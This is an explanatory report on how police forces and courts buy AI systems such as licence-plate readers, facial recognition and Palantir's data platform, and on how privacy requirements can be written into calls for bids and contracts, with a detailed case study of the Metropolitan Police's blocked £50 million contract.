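# Privacy Requirements in Government Purchases of AI Systems for Police and Courts

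## How police forces and courts buy software, and what a privacy requirement is

Public procurement is how government bodies buy goods and services from private companies. Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025) point out in *Want Accountable AI in Government?* that US cities typically buy school buses, office supplies and artificial intelligence under the same rules. Those rules fit software for police and courts poorly. Unlike a bus, a plate-search system keeps collecting personal data for as long as the contract runs, often on the vendor's own servers. The contract largely determines who may look at that data, how long it is kept and whether the vendor may use it for other purposes.

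Police and courts buy a few main kinds of AI system. License-plate readers are cameras that create searchable records of the plate, place and time of passing vehicles. Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with a stored set of faces. The live version checks faces in a camera feed against a watchlist and sends an alert when it finds a possible match. Case-analysis platforms combine records from many databases so that investigators can search them at once and see links between people, addresses and vehicles. Risk scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again, based on the defendant's record and circumstances. Judges consult these scores when deciding on bail, sentencing and release. Report-writing and transcription tools turn recordings and notes into text. Some US courts already use AI to sift evidence and draft reports, according to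 Route Fifty's *AI task force to help guide the tech's use in criminal justice* (2025).

Mistakes in such a purchase are hard to repair. In February 2026 the city council of Mountain View, California, voted unanimously to end its contract with Flock Safety, a large vendor of license-plate readers, after discovering that federal agencies had accessed the city's plate data without authorization (Mayors Innovation Project, *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*, 2026). Cancelling could prevent further unauthorized access, but it could not undo the access that had already occurred.

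### The steps of a purchase

The buyer is the public body that signs the contract. In the textbook sequence, it defines its need, researches the market, publishes a call for proposals, evaluates the proposals, picks a winner, signs a contract and, some years later, decides whether to renew. The UK government's *Procurement Act 2023* guidance collection groups much the same steps under four headings: plan, define, procure and manage.

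Defining the need probably matters more for personal data than any later step, because the buyer can still choose not to collect it. A police force that wants to find stolen cars needs an alert when a camera sees a plate on the stolen list. It does not need a searchable year of everyone else's journeys. If its staff write down "find stolen cars" and not "buy license-plate readers", vendors have room to offer the smaller system. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) contain similar advice: give vendors a clear problem statement instead of a detailed specification, and work out before going to market what data exists and whether vendors will see any of it. (The openness concerns the technology. Limits on data can be exact even when the call leaves the solution open.)

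Next, staff talk to vendors and watch demonstrations. This is the time to learn whether a customer can set the retention period, whether it can switch off sharing with other agencies, and where the servers are. A buyer that does not ask may write requirements that no product, or only one, can meet. The buyer must also decide whether vendors may try their products on real records. The UK government thinks releasing data is worth considering in some projects, provided that every vendor gets the same data at the same time and data-protection law permits it. It suggests masked or synthetic data as one safeguard.

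The call for proposals is the published document in which the buyer sets out what it wants and how it will judge proposals. Privacy limits belong in the call because vendors use it to set their prices and decide whether to compete. During evaluation, staff check each proposal against the call. For personal data, they check whether the vendor's statements are true, for instance by asking for a test account, an independent auditor's report or a sample access log, which records who searched which data, when and for what stated reason.

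The government then awards the contract, which in some US cities requires a public council vote. But a council may approve a purchase without examining it closely. *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (Crump, 2016) describes how Seattle's council approved a police surveillance drone without realizing what it was doing, and how Oakland's council spent two minutes reviewing a center networking all the city's surveillance systems.

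The contract sets out the vendor's obligations, and its terms can differ from what the elected body wanted. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported in June 2025 that an audit in Austin, Texas, had found contract language that allowed data to be kept longer than the city council's limit and could allow sharing with outside agencies. For this reason, the Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026), a purchasing guide for US justice agencies, lists terms to include in the contract before anyone signs.

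When a contract comes up for renewal, the buyer can read several years of access logs, ask for better terms, or end the contract. EFF (2025) counted at least 23 US jurisdictions that ended, cancelled or rejected Flock programs between February and December of that year. A council vote may not be enough to end a program. Denver's council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension in May 2025, but the mayor's office kept the cameras running while a task force reviewed them.

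### Routes that skip the call for proposals

Many purchases skip these steps. Johnson and colleagues interviewed nineteen employees of seven US cities and concluded that most guidance on responsible AI purchasing assumes a formal competition, so it does not apply to most AI acquisitions. Nineteen interviews cannot establish the exact share of acquisitions made without a formal competition, but the ways cities make them are well documented.

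In a direct award, the buyer gives the contract to one vendor without a competition. The UK government's *Guidance* on direct award, updated in March 2026, sets out the permitted grounds. They include extreme urgency that the buyer neither caused nor could have foreseen, products that only one vendor has the rights or the technical means to supply, and additions to an existing system where changing vendor would cause disproportionate technical difficulty. The last ground matters when buying a police data platform, because the format chosen in the first purchase can become a lawful reason to skip competition in the second. British buyers must nearly always publish a transparency notice before a direct award, so outsiders can examine the justification, though they have no rival proposal to compare it with.

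Under a framework agreement, one public body runs a competition and admits one or more vendors on set terms. Many other bodies can then place orders, with or without a further competition among those vendors. By that point, the body that set up the framework has already made many of the privacy decisions. Under the UK government's *Guidance on Frameworks* (2024), a later competition may use only the original award criteria, although the buyer may refine them. A police force running one can therefore refine an existing data protection criterion but cannot add a new one. An order placed without a further competition uses the framework's core terms, which the parties can change only under the Act's rules on contract modification.

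American cities do something close to this when they order from another body's contract, a practice known as cooperative purchasing or piggybacking. Sourcewell's *Cooperative Purchasing Program Document* (2025) says that the Minnesota-based cooperative awards master agreements after a competition, and that any state, city, county or other government unit may use them. Des Moines City Council's *Approving Procurement of License Plate Recognition Subscription Software* (2026) approves one such order from Motorola Solutions, for $157,200 over five years. The city held no competition of its own because its municipal code exempts cooperative contracts. When the council adopted the resolution on June 29, city staff were still negotiating a supplementary agreement with Motorola, and the council authorized them to finish. The resolution gives the price, the term and the cooperative contract number,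 but has no provision on retention, sharing or the vendor's use of the data. The Federation of American Scientists warns that cooperative purchasing can lock many governments into the same terms. Presumably it would spread good retention clauses as widely as bad ones.

Rules that apply only when a city spends money don't cover gifts and free pilots. According to Johnson and colleagues, Palantir, a data-analysis company, donated predictive policing software to New Orleans, so the deal needed no council debate. Key officials did not know about it, and the public found out in 2018. In Fall River, Massachusetts, the police department decided not to fund the $90,000 annual cost of the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, then kept using it when the company provided free access. Grants can have a similar effect. A $50,000 grant paid for the whole first year of a Flock system in Sumner, Washington, after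 which the city owed roughly $39,000 a year. The Fall River and Sumner examples come from EFF, which wants cities to refuse such offers outright and chooses its examples accordingly, but free offers and grants can bypass spending rules whether or not one shares that view.

Small purchases usually need no competition, and an employee can buy a cheap AI tool with a government purchasing card. Price is a poor guide to what a system does with personal data. *Adequate Procurement*, by the British campaign group Privacy International, argues that scrutiny should depend on a technology's risk, not its cost. It cites the original £1 contract under which Palantir supplied a Covid data store to Britain's National Health Service.

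Finally, vendors add AI features to products that a city already has, sometimes without notifying its staff. A department that bought a system to store reports may find that the system now summarizes them or matches the names in them, though nobody in the city government decided that it should. A contract clause that keeps new features off until the buyer approves them in writing would prevent this.

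### What a privacy requirement is

A privacy requirement is a condition in the call for bids or the contract that limits what a system or its vendor may do with personal data. The table lists eight types, each with example wording that might suit a license-plate reader. The examples are not taken from any signed contract.

| Type | What it settles | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected | What the system may take in | "The system shall record only the plate, an exterior image of the vehicle, the camera's location and the time." |
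| Purpose | What users may do with it | "Users may search the data only to investigate a recorded crime or to find a missing person." |
| Retention | How long it lasts | "The vendor shall delete each record, including backup copies, within 30 days of capture, unless the buyer has marked it as evidence in a numbered case." |
| Access and sharing | Who may see it | "No outside agency may search the data until the buyer has approved that agency in writing." |
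| Secondary use | What the vendor may do for its own ends | "The vendor shall not use the data, or anything derived from it, to develop, train or test any product." |
| Location and security | Where it sits and what protects it | "The vendor shall store the data only in the United Kingdom and encrypt it with keys that the buyer controls." |
| Logging | What trace a search leaves | "The system shall log the user, time, search terms and case number of every search, and no user shall be able to alter the log." |
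| Deletion at exit | What happens at the end | "Within 30 days of the contract's end, the vendor shall return the data in an open format, delete all copies and certify the deletion in writing." |

The purpose row is a contract version of purpose limitation, the rule in European and British law that data collected for one stated purpose may not be used for an incompatible one.

Tashea's *A Human Rights Approach to Justice Technology Procurement*, an essay with 18 questions for justice agencies to ask before they buy, raises many of the same issues: whether the system collects more data than the project needs, when data is deleted, who owns it, who has access to it, and how the vendor might profit from it outside the contract. Another question, which is easy to forget, is what happens to the data if the vendor closes, changes its business model or is sold. An exit clause that covers only the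 planned end of the contract would not settle this. The essay leaves out explicit police surveillance tools, but its questions are easy enough to apply to them.

The types of privacy requirement also depend on one another. A 30-day retention limit does little to protect privacy if forty other agencies can download the records on the first day, and a rule about what the records may be used for is nearly impossible to enforce without a log of their use.

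Many contracts say only something like "the vendor shall comply with all applicable privacy law", which the vendor must do anyway. Where the law doesn't limit how long police may keep plate records, a vendor can keep them for five years and still comply. Every bidder will also answer "yes" to such a requirement, so evaluators cannot use it to compare proposals. The 30-day requirement in the table can be tested. An evaluator can drive a car with a known plate past a camera, search for the plate 31 days later, and ask the vendor to show that it is also gone from the backups. The general clause still has some use because it covers duties the buyer overlooked, but it cannot replace the specific requirements.

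Buyers often have to do this translation alone. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024) reviewed 16 pieces of British legislation, guidance and policy and found no clear or comprehensive account of how local government should buy AI in the public interest. The documents contained more than 50 terms for various kinds of social benefit, and some documents used those terms interchangeably.

### Mandatory requirement, award criterion, contract term

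The same 30-day limit can enter a purchase in three ways. As a mandatory requirement, it excludes any proposal that offers 60 days, whatever its price or other merits. As an award criterion, it earns points with a stated weight, so a vendor offering 30 days scores higher on it, but one offering 60 days may still win on price. As a contract term, it binds the winner after signature and gives the buyer a remedy for a breach. A careful buyer makes the limit both a mandatory requirement and a contract term, because a promise in a proposal may not be binding unless the contract repeats it or incorporates the proposal.

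British law makes this distinction in its rule for awarding contracts. Under the *Procurement Act 2023*, in force since February 2025, the winning proposal is the one that satisfies the buyer's requirements and best satisfies the award criteria. The criteria must relate to the subject of the contract, be "sufficiently clear, measurable and specific", and be proportionate. The buyer must state their relative importance and whether failing any of them disqualifies a proposal. In some procedures the buyer may refine the criteria partway through, but it is unlikely to be allowed to add or remove a pass/fail test, according to the Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance assessing competitive tenders*. A buyer that omits a retention limit at the start may therefore be unable to make it mandatory later.

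The Act also provides for conditions of participation, which concern the company rather than its proposal. A buyer might use one to ask for proof that the vendor has the technical ability to keep police data secure, and may insist on evidence that someone other than the vendor can verify. Evaluators must judge these conditions separately from the proposal, so a vendor's general reputation for security earns no points under a criterion about the proposed system's design.

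Each mandatory privacy limit may reduce the number of vendors able to bid. If no suitable proposal arrives, and the buyer considers a competitive award impossible in the circumstances, British law lets it switch to a direct award. A call for bids with too many mandatory limits could therefore leave the buyer negotiating with a single vendor that faces no competition. Market research protects against this by showing which limits several vendors can already meet.

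### Controllers, processors and the impact assessment

European and British data-protection law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In a typical purchase the police force or court is the controller and the vendor is the processor, so the contract must bind the vendor to act only on the buyer's instructions. If the vendor uses the data for its own ends, the law treats it as a controller for that use, with a controller's duties. The secondary-use clause marks the boundary between the two roles. US law has no general equivalent for police data, so contracts there must provide more of the protection.

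A privacy impact assessment is a written analysis of what a system does with personal data, the risks to people, and the safeguards. European and British law calls it a data protection impact assessment, or DPIA, and requires the controller to complete one before starting any processing that is likely to pose a high risk. A buyer can therefore sign a contract before doing the assessment. Privacy International reports that the Italian city of Como carried out its DPIA for a system with Huawei technology only after awarding the contract, and that the document neither covered the effects of facial recognition nor assessed the accuracy of the algorithms.

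Privacy International wants buyers to conduct and publish the assessment before any award, and to let its results count in the choice of vendor. The UK government points out in its 2020 guidelines that nobody can fully assess a system whose specification is still unknown. It therefore advises buyers to begin the assessment at the design stage and return to it at each decision point, with a "go/no go" choice where appropriate. The two positions are compatible, because a first version can shape the call for tenders and a second can examine the leading proposals while the buyer is still free to reject them. Neither position supports what happened in Como, where the assessment came too late to affect the choice.

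### Competition, secrecy and disclosure

Procurement law makes part of a purchase public. A British buyer must publish a notice of the competition, and vendors must be able to learn the requirements and criteria before they bid. Information from vendors is harder to get, because companies treat designs and pricing as trade secrets and evaluators must keep each proposal from the other competitors during the competition. Tashea mentions a company that sought a protective order against a person who had requested public information about a police records system. Police also have reasons for secrecy, since someone who knows where the cameras are can drive around them.

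Together these leave outsiders with little information. According to *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law*, people who do not work with the police or the vendors have limited access to relevant data, and judges and legal scholars rely heavily on information from the companies themselves. Public-records laws can help, and they can also apply to private bodies. EFF reports that a Georgia court held that the Atlanta Police Foundation, a private body that buys equipment for the police, must comply with those laws for some of its purchases. The Atlanta Community Press Collective and Lucy Parsons Labs had brought the challenge.

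Privacy terms are among the easier parts of a contract to disclose because a retention period, a list of agencies with access, or a ban on training AI with the data does not reveal source code or camera positions. A buyer can announce in the call for proposals that it will publish these terms, so that vendors that object can choose not to bid.

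## The Metropolitan Police's blocked contract with Palantir

In May 2026 the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), which oversees London's Metropolitan Police and sets its budget, refused to approve a two-year, £50 million contract with Palantir. The company sued in June and settled in October. An unusual amount is known about this purchase because of the lawsuit and the earlier public argument between the force and its overseers. MOPAC's stated reasons for refusing had little to do with privacy, although the software would have processed intelligence reports, crime records and data from seized phones.

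### A trial on the force's own staff

In October 2025, after a BBC undercover investigation of the police, the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, promised to use data to spot patterns of bad behavior among his staff. In *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement*, a letter to City Hall, the Met's deputy commissioner, Jukes (2026), writes that the force had tried and failed several times to combine its workforce records. This time it bought a three-month trial of Foundry, Palantir's software for combining records from separate systems, which it later extended by three months. It ordered through G-Cloud 14, a national framework agreement for cloud services, without running its own competition.

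The Met's theory was that heavy sickness, absence or overtime correlates with failings in conduct, according to a spokesperson quoted in Police Professional's *MPS confirms the use of AI to spot potential misconduct*. The contract notice, reproduced in UK Spending's *Unified Data Platform Phase 1* (2026), adds the broader aim of combining back-office datasets for "enterprise reporting". It appeared on February 23, 2026, months into the trial.

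The contract was worth £489,999, according to Stotles' *Unified Data Platform Phase 1*, a copy of the notice on a tender-tracking site. The Met needs MOPAC's approval to spend more than £500,000. The price was £10,001 under that limit, which doesn't prove that anyone chose it to avoid scrutiny. In July 2026 the Met bought twelve more months for £1,959,996, exactly four times £489,999, so the smaller figure was probably the price of three months. The Nerve reported that the notice ran from February 1 to April 30, which is also three months. What the Met paid for the earlier months is unclear. If it paid a similar price, the whole trial cost more than £500,000, and whether it needed approval depends on whether the limit applies to each order or to the total. Jukes maintains that the extension complied with MOPAC's rules.

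Jukes calls the results "game changing". The software helped find officers in undeclared relationships, officers who hid associations they had a duty to declare, and evidence of fraud and sexual assault. It also found 7,000 "anomalies" that may indicate error or manipulation. He doesn't say how many of these turned out to be innocent, which would be the most useful figure to have before extending the method.

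### What the impact assessment left open

*Met Palantir pilot* (Adshead, 2026) examines the 34-page data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that the Met wrote for the trial. The trial processed data on more than 50,000 people, including health information, criminal offense data and information about vulnerable people.

One question on the form was whether the Met was using personal data only for the purposes for which it had collected them. The answer was no: "the data is used for additional purposes not originally specified." This is not automatically unlawful, since the law forbids only incompatible purposes, but the Met would have to explain why looking for misconduct is compatible with, for example, recording sick leave. Elsewhere the DPIA says that the Met was giving Palantir additional data to support "more holistic views". Buyers of case-analysis platforms generally struggle to say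 in advance which records they need, because the platforms' main attraction is that they find connections nobody thought to look for.

The Met's data protection officer, whose job is to advise the force on this law, saw a conflict with the rule that an organization should use only the data it needs. The DPIA also applies the *Bank Mellat* test, which British courts use to decide whether a measure that restricts rights is proportionate. The measure must have a sufficiently important aim, be rationally connected to that aim, be no more intrusive than necessary, and strike a fair balance. The Met had trouble showing a rational connection. According to the DPIA, analyzing "certain relevant data" might be rationally connected to preventing misconduct, but "transferring all data we hold" would not be unless the Met could show why it needed each category.

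Adshead does not report which lawful basis the Met claimed, and the right one is not obvious. Staff discipline falls under Britain's general data protection rules, which require an extra condition for health data, while criminal investigations fall under a separate law enforcement regime in Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018. Data from a tool that detects both absenteeism and sexual assault will repeatedly move between the two regimes.

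The Met was due to delete the data when the original contract ended on January 13, 2026, but it extended the trial instead. The data protection officer wrote that it was "not currently clear" what would happen to the data afterwards, and wanted to know whether Palantir would keep a copy or train its models on it. The officer assumed that if Palantir did train on the data, it would be a controller for that use and would need its own lawful basis. A buyer should settle these points before handing over any data.

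Adshead also identifies a lack of staff consultation, which officers complained about to The Nerve. The law requires controllers to seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate". A force looking for corrupt officers has good reason not to describe its searches to them in detail, but it could still have consulted the Police Federation, which represents officers, on the categories of data and how long to keep them. Some security controls were also incomplete. The Met declined to answer questions from Adshead's publication, *Computer Weekly*, about those controls, the absence of a tender and the fate of the data. A minister told Parliament that the Home Office does not review police forces' DPIAs, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Metropolitan Police* (2026).

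The DPIA also contains progress notes that are hard to reconcile with the Met's later account. An entry from March 12 recorded that users could not yet test even a minimal version of the product. Four days later, according to Jukes's timeline, senior officers briefed the deputy mayor on a pilot that they "had delivered" and on their ambition to use the approach elsewhere in the Met. Palantir's engineers may have been getting results from the data before ordinary users could try the product, in which case the trial tested the engineers more than the product.

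### From staff records to criminal investigations

The Met called the larger system Unified Operational Analytics. It was meant to link intelligence, crime and operational data, automate office work, and identify "high harm individuals and locations". Jukes estimates that searching 50 intelligence reports for about 50 names, which takes ten people around eight hours, would take one person an hour. He also estimates that analysis of a seized phone would fall from 48 hours to two. The staff-misconduct tool would have become part of the system.

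Could the trial's DPIA have served as the specification for all this? MOPAC seems to have had little else of the kind. Jukes's list of contacts with MOPAC includes a redacted DPIA for the trial, sent on April 28 at MOPAC's request, and none for the full system. (He says that the list is not complete.)

The trial's DPIA would have been a poor specification for the full system. The trial concerned the Met's own workforce, whereas the full system would have held data on suspects, victims, witnesses and people only mentioned in intelligence reports. Part 3 of the 2018 act requires police to distinguish between such groups as far as possible, but an assessment focused on sickness and overtime would not need to cover how software would tell a victim from a suspect. A DPIA is also the buyer's own analysis, so it does not bind the vendor.

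But its unanswered questions are easy to turn into contract requirements. The contract can require Palantir to delete any copy of the data and ban it from using the data for training. To address the warning about transferring everything, the contract can include a schedule that lists each category of data and the reason for including it, and prohibit the vendor from loading anything else. A buyer that cannot write this schedule is probably not ready to buy, though writing it would be hard for a product whose appeal lies in combining all the data.

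Jukes points out that the national framework came with agreed terms on data processing, security and exit. These presumably covered the basics, but they were written for public bodies buying back-office software, and a police intelligence platform needs more.

### How the Met chose its supplier

The Met considered four routes: a direct award without consulting the market, a desk-based assessment of products already on a national framework, a full competition within a framework, and an open competition. It chose the desk-based assessment, in which staff compare vendors' listed offerings with the buyer's needs without inviting proposals. It used a framework called Back Office Software 2. Only one offering qualified, which Jukes attributes to "the specialised nature of the Met's specification".

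He names no rejected rival, but says that some US competitors had begun to launch in Britain but were not yet mature, and that few suppliers could offer rapid data integration with engineers and secure data centers in the UK. Keeping police data in the country is a sensible privacy requirement, but it may have helped reduce the choice to one supplier. Published market research could have shown whether it did, or whether a rival could have met the requirement with six months' notice.

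The Met's executive committee endorsed the commercial approach on March 31 and conditionally approved a contract with the sole supplier just ten days later, on April 10.

The rule in dispute is MOPAC's scheme of delegation, an internal document from 2016 that determines which decisions the Met may make alone. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, said in a statement carried by Hackney Citizen's *City Hall scraps Met Police deal with Palantir* (2026) that the scheme required the Met to present its procurement strategy for approval, but the Met had asked MOPAC to approve the award without doing so. MOPAC had "specifically emphasised" the requirement beforehand, according to Morningstar's *London mayor Sadiq Khan blocks GBP50 million Met Police deal with Palantir*.

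Jukes replies that a MOPAC representative attended the March 31 meeting and did not object when the committee agreed to run the purchase and MOPAC's approval process in parallel. The Met sent MOPAC its papers on April 2 for a meeting on April 13, and MOPAC took the item off the agenda on April 10. These dates show plenty of contact, but they also show that the Met had identified its supplier before the April 13 meeting. The Met's own timeline therefore supports MOPAC on the narrow question of prior approval, since one representative's silence is not an approval.

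### The refusal

MOPAC spent another six weeks on the proposal. The Met sent it a 21-page assurance note, then answered MOPAC's 49 questions in 16 pages. On May 21 the deputy mayor for policing, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, rejected the contract. She called the missing approval a "clear and serious breach" of procedure, and MOPAC said the Met had seriously considered only Palantir, according to Alliance News' *London mayor Sadiq Khan blocks GBP50 million Met Police deal with Palantir* (2026). The purchase also created "legal and reputation risks" and might lock the Met into Palantir's technology, according to Novara Media's *Sadiq Khan Blocks £50m Palantir AI Deal With Met Police*.

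Senior officers had spent much of their time answering MOPAC's questions about data protection, access and the location of data. None of these issues appeared in the refusal letter, and Jukes presumes that MOPAC was satisfied on them. It is just as likely that MOPAC never had to decide, because the procedural failing alone was enough reason to refuse.

The Met's argument was financial. Jukes's letter shows that the Met had to cut 1,150 posts to balance its budget with or without the software, which was supposed to make about 500 of those cuts possible in back and middle offices. The refusal therefore changed where the cuts would fall, although *Met chief says London will be 'less safe' after Khan blocks Palantir* (Wood, 2026) presents the loss of the 1,150 posts as a result of it. The article reports Rowley's warning that London would be "less safe" by the end of the year because he would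 have to take 500 to 700 officers and staff out of frontline services. Moving the cuts could still affect safety, if the software would have worked as forecast.

The forecast deserves some doubt. The Met expected to save £27.3 million in the first year and £48.2 million in the second, against a cost of about £25 million a year, so nearly all the net gain would have come in the second year. Jukes defends the contract's one-year term, with an option for another year, as a safeguard against lock-in. But if the Met had left after the first year, it would have paid for the installation and lost most of the benefit, so it would have been under strong pressure to stay.

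### The lawsuit and the settlement

Palantir's complaint concerned a remark by a spokesperson for Khan, who before the refusal had mentioned concerns about giving public money to firms that "act contrary to London's values". Critics of Palantir object to its work for the Israeli military and US immigration enforcement. The company argued that MOPAC had unlawfully taken its "values and ethics" into account. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *Sadiq Khan's texts and emails to be searched* (2026), Palantir asked the High Court to declare the refusal unlawful, quash it, and order MOPAC to award it the contract.

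MOPAC denied that values had played any part in its decision. Its court filings cited the unapproved strategy and the single supplier, according to Reuters' *Palantir says UK police contract wrongly blocked over perceived 'values'* (2026). Its lawyers also went further than MOPAC had in May, arguing that the Met's strategy was unlawful or carried an unacceptable risk of being unlawful, so MOPAC could only refuse. This argument might have defeated the claim even if the judge had found that values influenced the decision. Jukes had insisted in June that there had been no breach of law, only a disagreement about an internal scheme.

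The judge set the trial for January 2027. In September MOPAC agreed to a search of the mayor's texts and emails for relevant material. The parties settled on October 14. MOPAC confirmed that it had not based its decision on Palantir's values or ethics, and acknowledged that reports of the spokesperson's statement "could have incorrectly created the impression" that it had. *Sadiq Khan backs down from comments about Palantir's 'values'* (Prinsley, 2026) describes this as an admission that the mayor's office had created the impression, which is stronger than the statement it quotes. The case is understood to have cost taxpayers up to £3.3 million.

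Koopman (2026), in *Khan climbdown*, and Prinsley both present the settlement as a retreat by the mayor. It was a retreat in tone, since Khan went on to praise Palantir's contribution to London, but Palantir did not get the contract. It got a statement that it is free to bid in a new competition and that MOPAC has no policy against it.

Because there was no trial, no judge ruled on whether the Met could lawfully spend £50 million on the basis of a desk-based assessment that found one supplier, or whether it broke the scheme of delegation. MOPAC's account of its own motives was also never tested in court. The settlement leaves open how far a buyer may weigh a vendor's conduct elsewhere. Disapproval of a vendor's other customers would make a weak award criterion, because it has little to do with the subject of the contract. A buyer worried about a US company's exposure to American demands for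 data can better address that risk in the call for proposals, for example by requiring encryption keys that only the buyer holds.

In June MOPAC allowed the trial to run for another 12 months while the Met held an open competition for the longer-term contract, according to Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot* (2026). The Met made this purchase by direct award from Back Office Software 2, the same framework it had used for the blocked contract, according to the notice in Stotles' *Culture, Standards & Integrity Ecosystem (CSIE) Capability*. On December 2 Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir UK, told a London Assembly committee that the Met was running a pilot on "integrity problems". His description matches the staff-misconduct trial, so Palantir had probably never stopped working with the Met, although Jaffer (2026) treats the pilot as a comeback in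 *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns*.

### What the Procurement Act would have made public

The Procurement Act 2023 requires a series of public notices. These are the main ones for a purchase of this size.

| Notice | When the buyer publishes it | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary market engagement (UK2) | Before the tender notice, if the buyer consults vendors first | What the buyer is thinking of buying |
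| Tender (UK4) | At the start of a competition | The requirements and how to bid |
| Transparency (UK5) | Before a direct award | The chosen vendor and the legal ground |
| Contract award (UK6) | Before signature, usually followed by a wait of at least eight working days | The winner, in time for rivals to object |
| Contract details (UK7) | Within 30 days of signature | Price and dates; above £5 million, the contract itself must follow within 90 days of signature |

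Most of this did not apply to the Met's orders from Palantir. Orders from a framework stay under the law that governed the framework, and Back Office Software 2 was set up under the older Public Contracts Regulations 2015, according to the July notice. Those rules did not require the Met to announce an order from the framework before placing it. Mercell's *Culture, Standards & Integrity Ecosystem (CSIE) Capability* labels the July notice "voluntary ex ante transparency". Under the older rules, a buyer that publishes such a notice and waits ten days before signing gains some protection against a court later cancelling the contract.

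The Met does use the new system for other purchases. The Metropolitan Police (2026) published a market engagement notice on January 16 for software to improve its case files, and a tender notice, Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime's *Case File Quality* (2026), followed on February 4. The Metropolitan Police's *DPIA Processing Tool* (2025) is a transparency notice for a £26,590 product that helps staff write DPIAs. The force gave more formal warning of that purchase than the rules required for a £50 million data platform.

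If the Act had applied to a direct award outside any framework, the Met would have needed one of the Act's legal grounds, and none fits well. The budget gap was urgent but foreseeable, since the Met and MOPAC had been discussing it since the autumn. The single-supplier ground requires that no reasonable alternative exist, and a desk exercise is weak evidence of that. Another ground covers prototypes and novel products developed for the buyer, which might suit a true experiment, but Foundry was already on sale.

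A transparency notice is not much of a safeguard by itself. When the Ministry of Defence bought £240.6 million of Palantir software in December 2025, it published its transparency notice, *UK5* (2025), at 1:39 p.m. and its award notice, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2025), at 1:53 p.m. Rivals had 14 minutes between the two, so they could realistically object only during the waiting period after the award notice.

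The Act lets buyers withhold trade secrets and other information likely to harm someone's commercial interests if published, from both these notices and the published contract, but only where an overriding public interest favors secrecy. Pricing methods may qualify, but privacy terms rarely would. Buyers may also withhold information to safeguard national security, and can take a whole contract outside the Act for the same reason. Parts of the Met's work, such as counter-terrorism, could justify this, but a tool for checking overtime records could not. The defense ministry published the vendor, the value and a description even for software that supports live military operations.

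### How a pilot favors its vendor

Palantir will enter the new competition with its software already running at the Met. Its engineers have spent months learning how the force's old systems store data and building connections to them. A rival must include the cost of that work in its price, even if it has to guess the amount.

The trial also shaped what the Met asked for. Jukes writes that the trial's speed was "why we were ambitious in designing the requirements" for the larger system. The Met then compared those requirements with the market and found one supplier that could meet them. This can happen without bad faith, because people who have watched one product work tend to describe their needs in terms of what it does.

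A longer pilot also helps the vendor, because once staff rely on the product, ending the pilot looks like a loss. Jukes asked MOPAC to keep the capability going so that the benefits would not disappear. Each extension gives users more practice with the product and delays deletion of the data. A long enough pilot might even help the Met justify a direct award on the grounds of technical difficulty.

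Pilots are still useful because they show how software behaves on the buyer's own untidy records, which no sales demonstration can do, and a failed trial costs far less than a failed £50 million contract. The Act also partly addresses the imbalance by requiring a buyer that consults vendors before a competition to make sure that none gains an unfair advantage, and to exclude any vendor whose advantage it cannot remove. Whether a paid trial counts as consultation is debatable, but the Met could apply the same principle by giving every bidder the trial's results, a description of the data systems, and masked records to test on.

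Protections are easiest to set at the start, in the pilot contract. It can fix an end date, give the buyer ownership of the connections the vendor builds, and require deletion of the data on the last day unless the buyer publishes its reasons for an extension. The buyer can also write the requirements for the full system before the pilot begins and publish any later changes. Vendors that took no part in the pilot could then see which requirements came from the police and which came from the product being tested.

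## Britain's national purchasing framework for live facial recognition

British police have a dedicated framework for buying live facial recognition, BLC0168, whereas the Met looked for its data platform on a framework for back-office software. BlueLight Commercial set up BLC0168 through an open competition and admitted three vendors. ID Tech's *UK Police Launch £20M Framework for Facial Recognition Software Procurement* (2025) describes BlueLight Commercial as the national procurement body for UK policing. On paper, this is a much better way to choose a supplier than the Met's desk-based assessment. It is hard to tell from outside whether it is also better for privacy, because neither the call for bids nor the award notice mentions privacy.

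### What the notices reveal

BlueLight Commercial published its call for bids, *National Framework for Live Facial Recognition Software* (2024), on November 18. The company estimated the framework's value at £20 million over 48 months and gave vendors 25 days to bid. The notice describes the software in one sentence and does not mention accuracy, how long data is kept, where it is held or how the vendor may use it. Price would not be the only award criterion, but "all criteria are stated only in the procurement documents".

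According to the notice, a tender portal offered "unrestricted and full direct access, free of charge" to those documents. But such portals serve bidders and often remove documents after the deadline, and neither the call nor the later award notice reproduces the specification. Someone who first learns of the technology when police deploy it locally in 2026 would probably have to request a copy of the specification.

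The award notice, BlueLight Commercial's *National Framework for Live Facial Recognition Software* (2025), followed on April 7. Thirteen vendors bid, ten of them small or medium-sized companies, and NEC Software Solutions UK, Digital Barriers Services and Bedroq won. The notice weights price at 35% and "Quality including Social Value" at 65%. Social value means wider benefits such as local jobs or lower emissions, so an unknown share of the 65% was unrelated to how the software handles faces.

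Privacy may have accounted for much of the remaining weight or for only a few points. It may instead have been a mandatory requirement, which would be a stronger protection but would not appear in the weights. The notice has no scores and no reasons for the ten rejections, so a citizen cannot find out whether any vendor lost because of how it treats personal data.

### How a force places an order

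BlueLight Commercial began the competition before the Procurement Act 2023 took effect, so the 2015 regulations govern the framework and its orders. As under the Act, a force can order directly or hold a smaller competition among the framework's vendors, and it can refine the terms for its own order but cannot substantially change them. For example, a force can set a 24-hour retention period if the framework leaves the period open, but it might be unable to stop vendors from reusing images to improve their products if the framework allows it.

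In October 2025, British Transport Police (2025), which polices Britain's railways, awarded Bedroq an eleven-month contract worth £140,234.40, starting November 10. The contract notice describes it as a "call-off from a framework agreement" without naming the framework. It is probably BLC0168, since Bedroq is on that framework and the product is live facial recognition. The stated purpose is to find people wanted for priority offenses, wanted on warrant or unlawfully at large. The notice mentions signs at each location but has no terms on data.

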